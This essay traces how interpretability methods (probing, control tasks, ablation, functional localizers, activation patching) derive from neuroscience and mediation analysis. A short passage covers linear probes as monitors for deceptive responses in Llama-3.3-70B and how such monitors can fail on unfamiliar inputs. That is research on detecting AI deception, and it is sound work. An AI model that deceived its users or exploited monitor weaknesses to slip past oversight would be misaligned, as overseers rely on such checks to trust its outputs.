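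In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) write that the idea originated in neuroscience and that several groups later introduced it to the study of artificial networks. Neuroscientists had the idea first, but this doesn't show that the later groups learned it from them. Adi and colleagues probably invented it independently, as did Alain and Bengio. The other two groups may have too, though this is less certain. The resemblance is less surprising given that neuroscientists had taken their classifiers from machine learning, so both fields were applying the same standard tool to lists of numbers.

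The two lines of research had already been combined in 2013, when Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained a neural network on photographs from an earlier fMRI study and ran MVPA on the layer that encoded objects. The results agreed with Haxby's study and also with a second fMRI study that seemed to contradict it. If one simple network can produce both sets of findings, neither set is enough to decide between the two teams' theories.

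### Syntax as distance

A part of speech labels a single word, but syntax also connects words to each other. Linguists draw these connections as a parse tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef is the one without food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

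Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's activations reproduce these distances. Activations must encode many things besides syntax, so the probe first applies a table of weights *B*, which can pick out some directions and shrink others. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* is then

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

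which means: subtract one activation vector from the other, multiply by *B*, square every number in the result and add them up. Training adjusts *B* to make this figure as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, for every pair of words in every training sentence. The same *B* has to work for all sentences.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose a word has three neighbours in the tree. Each neighbour should be 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other neighbours. Ordinary distances can't satisfy this, because every pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word. Squared distances can, if the neighbours lie in perpendicular directions from the word.

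A program reconstructs the tree by joining all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. This shows which words are connected but not which depends on which. A second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree, from the squared length of its transformed vector. The deeper of two connected words depends on the other.

The table gives results in per cent on newspaper sentences. ELMo is an LSTM-based language model from 2018.

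| Activations | Links recovered | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| None: join each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The untrained layer reaches 59.8 per cent, so training accounts for about 23 points of the 82.5. The trees also take up surprisingly few dimensions, since letting *B* keep more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large did not improve the result.

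Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural network probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the narrower claim that a simple geometric rule recovers the whole tree. The rule may not recover only syntax. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2021 that syntactic probes trained on ordinary text did worse on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, though they usually still beat the baselines. This suggests that some of the original score came from meaning.

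### The decoder's dictum

Haxby and colleagues found that voxel patterns distinguish objects, and inferred from this how the cortex represents them. Hewitt and Manning concluded that syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of ELMo and BERT. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the assumption behind such claims the decoder's dictum, and argue that it is false. The dictum is that if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

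According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), neural activity represents something if it serves to pass that information on to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A classifier's success shows only that the information is there. Neuroscientists argued that if a linear classifier can read the information in one step, a neuron further along could too, because a neuron also roughly adds up weighted inputs.

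Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "greedy" and will exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best example is visual motion. Most neurons in area V5, also called MT+, encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5. Someone applying the dictum to these results would wrongly conclude that V1 is the area specialised for motion.

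A failure to decode information from a brain region also does not prove that the information is absent. Single-neuron recordings show that certain patches of the macaque brain strongly encode whose face the animal sees, but a classifier could not recover this from fMRI of the same patches.

Neuroscientists also commonly warn about "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could name objects from retinal activity, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, a language model's first layer has the whole text available before the model has processed it, so the accuracy of an unlimited probe at that layer would mostly measure the probe's own ability.

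### Is the probe doing the work?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a number. Nothing about English helps with this control task, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

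selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task but cannot memorise much. The results below are percentages for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

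The three probes are almost equally accurate. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned the meaningless labels nearly perfectly, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The usual safeguard is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer probably makes it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

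Control tasks have drawn criticism too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, while a control task always gives it the same label. The best way to solve such a task is pure memorisation, and the task is not much like language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. When the activations make a property easy to extract, a probe learns it from few examples and the message is short, but a probe that has to memorise needs a long message even if its final accuracy is high.

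Another check is to probe an untrained network, as Hewitt and Manning did with their LSTM layer. Earlier studies had already used such baselines, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones when the experiments were badly designed.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond, but it had not corrected for the very large number of voxels that an fMRI study tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 in every 1,000 voxels will pass by chance. The study became a famous warning in a wider reassessment of statistics in brain imaging.

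*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explicitly borrows the warning and applies it to neural networks. In place of the salmon, it uses an untrained BERT model with random weights. In activations from 300 sentences of film reviews, some components correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A standard correction would remove those correlations. A probe on the same random network also beat guessing, which is harder to fix because the effect is real. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

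The proposed remedy is to run the same probe on many random copies of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Three experiments then compared trained models with such copies:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
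- For part of speech, only the middle layers stood out.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the experimenters kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised the layers above. A probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation from the word vectors alone and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

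These results are easy to overinterpret. The other layers of BERT also contain information about part of speech, since much of it comes with the words and survives random processing. The comparison measures what training added. The models are also small and old, so the sentiment result is weak evidence about a large current model. Still, the test is hard to dispute as a standard of evidence, and it takes little compute.

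### Does the model use the information?

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, inserted a property at random into half the inputs of an artificial dataset, and probes could still decode it. Ivanova and colleagues cite this result when they argue that a decodable property need not matter to the task.

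Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg introduced a more direct test in 2021, amnesic probing. It removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. To remove part of speech, for example, they train a linear probe and then delete the direction it relies on. For one direction *w*, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

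If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4), and a probe along *w* can no longer detect the property. Other directions may still carry it, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat the process until no linear probe predicts the property better than guessing. The model then completes its prediction from the altered activations. Removing any direction may harm the model's predictions, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

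They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on a property. This is the network version of Ritchie's objection. Amnesic probing has limits too. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part of speech from an early layer will harm the model even if it only processes that information several layers later. The test can therefore show that the information matters without showing where the model uses it. (Activation patching, a later family of causal tests, tries to narrow this down.)

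### Advice from neuroscience

By 2021, researchers were deliberately applying ideas from neuroscience to AI. Ivanova and Zaslavsky, both at MIT, wrote a paper that year with Hewitt, who had co-developed the structural probe and control tasks. The paper grew out of a collaboration at a computational neuroscience conference, and its main advice is to decide what a probe is for before designing it.

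One choice is the direction of prediction. Nearly all probes of networks were decoders, which predict a property from the activations. Neuroscientists also use encoders, which predict the activations from the property and measure how much of the variation the property explains. A decoder might recover both the sounds of words and their syntax from a layer. If an encoder shows that sounds explain far more of the variation, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. The comparison has to be fair, however, because a feature set that lists every letter of every word will explain more variation than syntactic labels while giving little insight into the layer.

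The other choice is how flexible to make the probe, which Ivanova and colleagues argue depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher who only wants to know whether a property can be predicted from the activations can use the most powerful classifier available. To test whether the next layer could use that property, the researcher should choose a probe that imitates the layer. Neuroscientists often use linear probes for this, but most steps between layers in a language model are non-linear, so a linear probe may underestimate what the next layer can use. When the goal is to discover structure, a simpler mapping makes the result more interesting, and this is the best argument for the structural probe. Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to limit a probe that will guide an experiment that alters the activations.

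This seems more useful than searching for a single best probe, though it makes results harder to compare. Two studies may report accuracy for the same property and layer but measure different things.

### Probes as monitors in 2025 and 2026

Linear probes are still common, and many newer ones are designed to detect signs of unwanted behaviour rather than parts of speech. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In their tests, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. The researchers still judged the probe insufficient as a defence. The same year, the interpretability company Goodfire described a system for the Japanese firm Rakuten that detects personal information. It uses probes on the features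 of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts.

Brain researchers had already separated this kind of work from the study of representation. Hebart and Baker (2017) attribute some of the confusion about decoding to its use for both practical prediction and interpreting brain function. A deception monitor is mainly for practical prediction. As long as its alarm goes off at the right times, it matters little whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe found.

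But a monitor has to keep working on inputs unlike its training data, and a probe that has picked up a correlate of deception, such as the style of the training examples, will fail when the correlate disappears. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) states a similar concern in its title. It cites Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and a 2012 paper by the psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny, who argued that experimenters should treat their stimuli as a random sample, just as they treat their participants. For a probe, this means testing many prompts before drawing a conclusion about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks and selectivity for judging whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model or the probe.

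## Ablation: lesion studies and functional localizers in networks

A probe can find information that a model never uses, and brain scans have the same limitation. Neurologists have long addressed this by studying people with brain damage. If a patient loses an ability after damage to one region, the ability probably depended on that region. Ablation applies the same reasoning to a network.

### Single and double dissociations

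In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say little more than "tan" but understood much of what people said to him. After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage disrupts one ability and largely spares another, a single dissociation. It suggests that speaking and understanding depend on different parts of the brain, but mild damage to one shared system might produce the same pattern if speaking is harder than understanding.

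In 1874 Carl Wernicke described people with the opposite pattern, who had damage further back in the brain and spoke fluently but understood little. Together the two patterns form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, because speaking would have to be the harder task for one patient and the easier one for the other.

In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza spelled out that all such arguments about the healthy mind assume a patient's behaviour reflects the normal system minus the damaged part, with everything else working as before. This assumption often fails because patients relearn skills and find ways around their difficulties. A trained network with fixed weights can't relearn anything, so it should fit the assumption better.

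### A network with dyslexia

In 1991 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice deliberately damaged a network to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. People with the disorder may read "peach" as "apricot", a word with a related meaning, but they also confuse words that look alike.

Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn the letters of 40 short words into sets of semantic features. Feedback connections then pulled any roughly correct set of features towards the exact meaning of the nearest word. When they removed connections or added noise to them, the network sometimes settled on a neighbouring word instead. Damage almost anywhere produced both visual and semantic errors. Earlier explanations of this combination had generally required damage at more than one site.

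Hinton and Shallice used their network to explain the patients, so it was useful to the extent that its errors resembled human ones. Interpretability researchers want to explain the network itself, whether or not it resembles a person.

In 1995 David Plaut described a related network in which damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage in another place did the reverse. Neither part of the network was dedicated to abstract or to concrete words, so both groups have reason not to infer specialized parts from a double dissociation like this one alone.

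### Two units that remember the subject

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used ablation to find out how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects. The paper describes its approach as inspired by neuroscience, so the borrowing is documented. Yair Lakretz worked at a brain-imaging centre near Paris with his co-author, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In 2026, Dehaene also wrote a commentary on research into the AI model Claude.

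They studied an English LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of structure and number, and ran the usual agreement test. They then repeated the test once for each of the 1,300 units, with only that unit's activation fixed at zero.

Units 776 and 988 stood out. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

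| Words before the verb | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 988 carries grammatical number for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. Finding this double dissociation between single units depended on well-chosen sentences. On Linzen's mixed set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988 made little difference.

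Removing any single unit did not harm the network's performance on easy sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues suspected that several units shared the work, so they trained a linear probe on the rest of the network. The probe could decode the subject's number for a few words, until another noun arrived and the activations switched to that noun's number. They identified ten units that carried this short-range information, and removing all ten together did harm performance on the easy sentences. A search that removes one unit at a time will miss any function that several units share.

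The remaining question was how units 776 and 988 avoid the same mistake when "cars" comes between "boy" and its verb. A regression that predicted how many phrases were still open at each word pointed to a small group of units, including unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to its verb and then drops sharply. Unit 1150 has strongly positive connections to the "keep" gates of both number units and strongly negative connections to their "write" gates. While active, it therefore helps the number units keep their stored values and prevents new nouns from overwriting them. Ablation identified the important units, but explaining how they worked required tracing their connections.

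A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), tested the limits of this mechanism on sentences in which one long dependency sits inside another. The network performed below chance on some of the inner verbs. People also found these verbs hard but stayed above chance.

### Finding the language network in a brain

Removing units one by one is slow in a large model. Neuroscientists use functional localizers to decide where to look. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging several brains blurs them together with neighbouring areas. In 2010 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced a localizer that finds the language areas in each person separately. Volunteers read sentences and strings of made-up words in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more strongly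 to the sentences.

A region can respond during a task without being necessary for it, and a localizer measures only the response. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* used a localizer to select the most responsive 10 per cent of voxels within each of six broad areas. These voxels also responded when people judged whether pictures showed plausible events. Yet two people with severe damage to their language areas could still make such judgements.

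### The localizer on language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to language models, with stimuli from Fedorenko's laboratory. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. For each unit they calculated

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

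where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the unit's average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose the averages are 3 and 2 and both variances are 1.2. Then *t* = 1/√(0.005 + 0.005) = 10. If the variances were 120, the same difference would give a *t* of only 1. The score therefore favours units that respond differently and do so reliably.

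The units with the highest scores form the model's "language network". Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 units at its layer outputs, so the top 1 per cent is 1,310 units. AlKhamissi and colleagues located these units in 18 models and ablated them in ten. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model and averaged the results of three draws. The table shows percentage accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

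| Model | Intact | Without top 0.125% | Without top 1% | Without random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 83.4 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 81.1 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.8 | 81.4 | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| Average of all ten | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |

Removing 46 of Gemma-2B's nearly 37,000 units was enough to bring the model close to guessing. When the top 1 per cent of units were removed from Mistral-7B, it continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still produced the familiar ending when random units were removed.

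In an article from their university, EPFL, the researchers compare this to a stroke that severely impairs language but leaves other abilities intact. The paper is more cautious, noting that a model without these units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task given in words. Many people with damage to the language network can still do arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that the units matter, but not that they serve language alone. Sentences also differ from non-words in many ways, including meaning, grammar and familiarity, and the localizer does not show which of these a unit responds to.

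### Localizers for reasoning and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One contrasts hard with easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which becomes more active in difficult tasks of many kinds. The other contrasts ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, to find the areas that people use to reason about what others think (theory of mind).

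Only three of ten models showed specialised units for reasoning, and four for theory of mind. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the theory-of-mind units cut accuracy on false-belief questions from 50.7 to 17.8 per cent, but so did removing random units.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results from a larger test, which covered 11 language models and five models that also process images. The test added a second control, the units with the lowest activation. Removing the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic localizer even mattered more for theory of mind than units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

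The small number of stories may be part of the problem. With 20 stories and tens of thousands of units, some units will respond differently to the two sets by chance, as some voxels did in the dead salmon. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

Narrower grammatical contrasts have worked better. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, including Fedorenko (2025), replaced the sentences and non-words with BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of the 67 sets of pairs, they used half of the pairs to select the top 1 per cent of units and the other half to measure the damage from ablating them. Averaged over seven models, accuracy fell by 7.61 per cent, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. The drop ranged from 20.91 per cent in a Gemma model to 0.76 per cent in a DeepSeek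 model.

They also found that subject-verb agreement shares units with other kinds of agreement, such as those in "these books" and "the girl saw herself". The overlap between kinds of agreement was 15 to 23 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Linguists group the kinds of agreement together on theoretical grounds, and the models seem to group them in a similar way.

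### Do selective units matter?

Localizers assume functional specialization: different parts of a network do different jobs, and the part that responds most to a task is the part that does it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the second half of this assumption in networks that classify images. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

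selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

In networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. In later layers, the two were unrelated. A neuroscientist who studied only the units with clear preferences would therefore have had no better chance of finding the important ones.

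One reply is that overall accuracy is too blunt a measure. In 2018 Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single unit barely changed a network's overall accuracy but could badly damage its recognition of particular classes. Redundancy is another problem, as it was with the short-range units in Lakretz's LSTM. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity considered harmful* that studies that remove many units in sequence have found selectivity mildly beneficial.

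Leavitt and Morcos also saw a more basic limit to ablation. It can show whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether the network had to develop them. They therefore penalised selectivity during training. According to their companion paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases it made them perform worse.

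This does not rule out specialised units, since the number units in Lakretz's LSTM were both selective and important. But importance has to be tested separately from selectivity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that, in language models, how consistently a grammatical phenomenon activated the same units did not predict how much harm removing them did.

### Does the rest of the network carry on as before?

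There is also evidence against Caramazza's assumption. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The later layers responded differently to the altered input without any change in their weights, so the network had not relearned anything. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that a component was unimportant or that others compensated for it.

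Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a unit's output normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike those in training. The model may then fail because the input is unfamiliar, not because it lacks the unit's information. To check for this, researchers often set the unit to its average activation instead. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues did so, the selected units still mattered more than random ones. Researchers can also insert the unit's value from a different input, as in activation patching.

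### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion studies on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and, in a closely related version, the Atari games console of the 1970s. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's "behaviours", then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

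Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. These transistors are not specialised for that game, although a neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain might announce a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Each is a small part of a general component, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, and only one of the three games happens to need that part.

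*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks the few in which only the display fails, and finds that all of them have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display depends on the video card, but this does not explain how the computer works.

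Jonas and Kording suggest a partial defence of lesion studies. Starting a game involves almost everything a processor does, and they write that the lesions might have been more informative if they had made the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. Minimal pairs narrow the task in a similar way for language models. "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars" require the same processing except for number, which is probably why Lakretz's lesions led to a mechanism.

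Another reply, from Lindsay (2022) in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, is that trained networks are a better test of these tools than a microprocessor. Like brains, they spread their computations over many simple units and acquire their abilities by learning. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, which Lindsay considers an advantage because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it.

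The paper proposes a programme of tests but does not carry any out. It sorts the outcomes of an analysis into four grades, from lowest to highest: an uninterpretable result, one that gives some intuition, one that suggests a specific new experiment, and one whose prediction that experiment confirms. Researchers would choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every outcome, including failures. By this standard, a list of important units is only a first step, because researchers must still use it to predict what the network will do next.

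### Double dissociations in 2026

A transistor that matters for one game tends not to matter consistently for similar games. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much every unit in the feed-forward networks affected the answer and selected the top 0.1 per cent. They then replaced those units' activations with values from a different version of the problem and tested the model on all the other tasks.

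| Units disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language units produced grammatical errors but mostly spared reasoning, while disrupting the physical-reasoning units produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is much closer to the classic pattern in patients than the earlier localizer results were, probably because Han and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how strongly they responded, and used language tasks that isolated particular points of grammar and word meaning.

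Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could make them seem to share mechanisms. Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed only the broad division between language and everything else. The comparison with the brain is less secure, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a scanner and their assignment to brain networks is an informed guess.

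How researchers rank units can also determine whether a double dissociation appears. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for separate Chinese and English units in 17 models. They first ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the top Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the top English units clearly hurt English more in only five. They then ranked units in nine of the models by how much more strongly each unit responded to one language than the other. With this ranking, each effect was significant in seven models. They conclude that most models have some language-specific units, but that which language stands out depends on how the analyst defines importance.

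Other researchers have based their tests on aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scored damaged models on a battery of aphasia-like symptoms. Damage to feed-forward networks led to vague, formulaic or wandering text, and damage to attention produced a different set of symptoms. The paper does not claim that the models have aphasia in the clinical sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that lesions could isolate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but that the profiles resembling particular types of aphasia overlapped heavily. Clinical categories may therefore be a poor guide to how functions are divided within a language model.

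## Activation patching: from mediation analysis to circuits

In activation patching, a researcher copies the activation of one part of a network from a run on one text into a run on another, and measures how the output changes. For example, if the two texts differ only in the number of the subject, and the patch turns "is" into "are", then the activation carried the subject's number. Removing the part would show whether the model needs it, but would reveal little about the information it carries. The reasoning behind patching comes from mediation analysis, which psychologists and epidemiologists use to study how a cause produces its effect.

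### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that students who sleep longer get better exam marks. Sleep might help by improving their concentration, or in some other way. Concentration is then a possible mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny described a way of testing such explanations that became standard in their field. Leaving out the constant terms, it uses two regression equations:

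*M* = *aX*

*Y* = *c*′*X* + *bM*

Here *X* is hours of sleep, *M* is a concentration score and *Y* is the exam mark. The direct effect of sleep is *c*′, the indirect effect through concentration is *a* × *b*, and the total effect is their sum. If *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 and *c*′ = 1, an extra hour of sleep adds four marks, three of them through concentration.

These equations assume straight-line relationships, and the result is misleading if something unmeasured, such as anxiety, affects both concentration and marks. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2001, gave more general definitions. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Write *Y*(*x*, *m*) for the outcome with treatment *x* and mediator *m*, and *M*(*x*) for the value the mediator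 takes under treatment *x*. With 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug,

total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

Here are some invented recovery scores:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40 | 45 |
| Drug | 60 | 70 |

If everyone on the drug takes aspirin and nobody else does, the total effect is 70 − 40 = 30. The direct effect is 60 − 40 = 20 and the indirect effect is 45 − 40 = 5. The other five points arise because the two medicines work better together, so direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total.

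The indirect effect concerns a patient who does not take the drug but does take the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. Statisticians have to estimate these quantities from groups of people because no doctor can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same neural network both ways.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. A change in the text corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the model's prediction to the outcome. They cite Pearl, Robins and Greenland for the method, so the borrowing from causal inference is documented. Baron and Kenny's regressions do not seem to have been the source, although psychologists share that tradition.

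They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype and the one that fits it:

*y* = *P*("he") / *P*("she")

In their worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so *y* is about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and *y* rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in *y*, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

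The indirect effect was the change in the model's output when "nurse" stayed in the prompt but the chosen neurons were given the activations they would have had for "man". The direct effect was the change when "man" replaced "nurse" in the prompt but those neurons kept their "nurse" values.

They did this for 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training. Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the word vectors or the first layer. The neurons' separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, whereas changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

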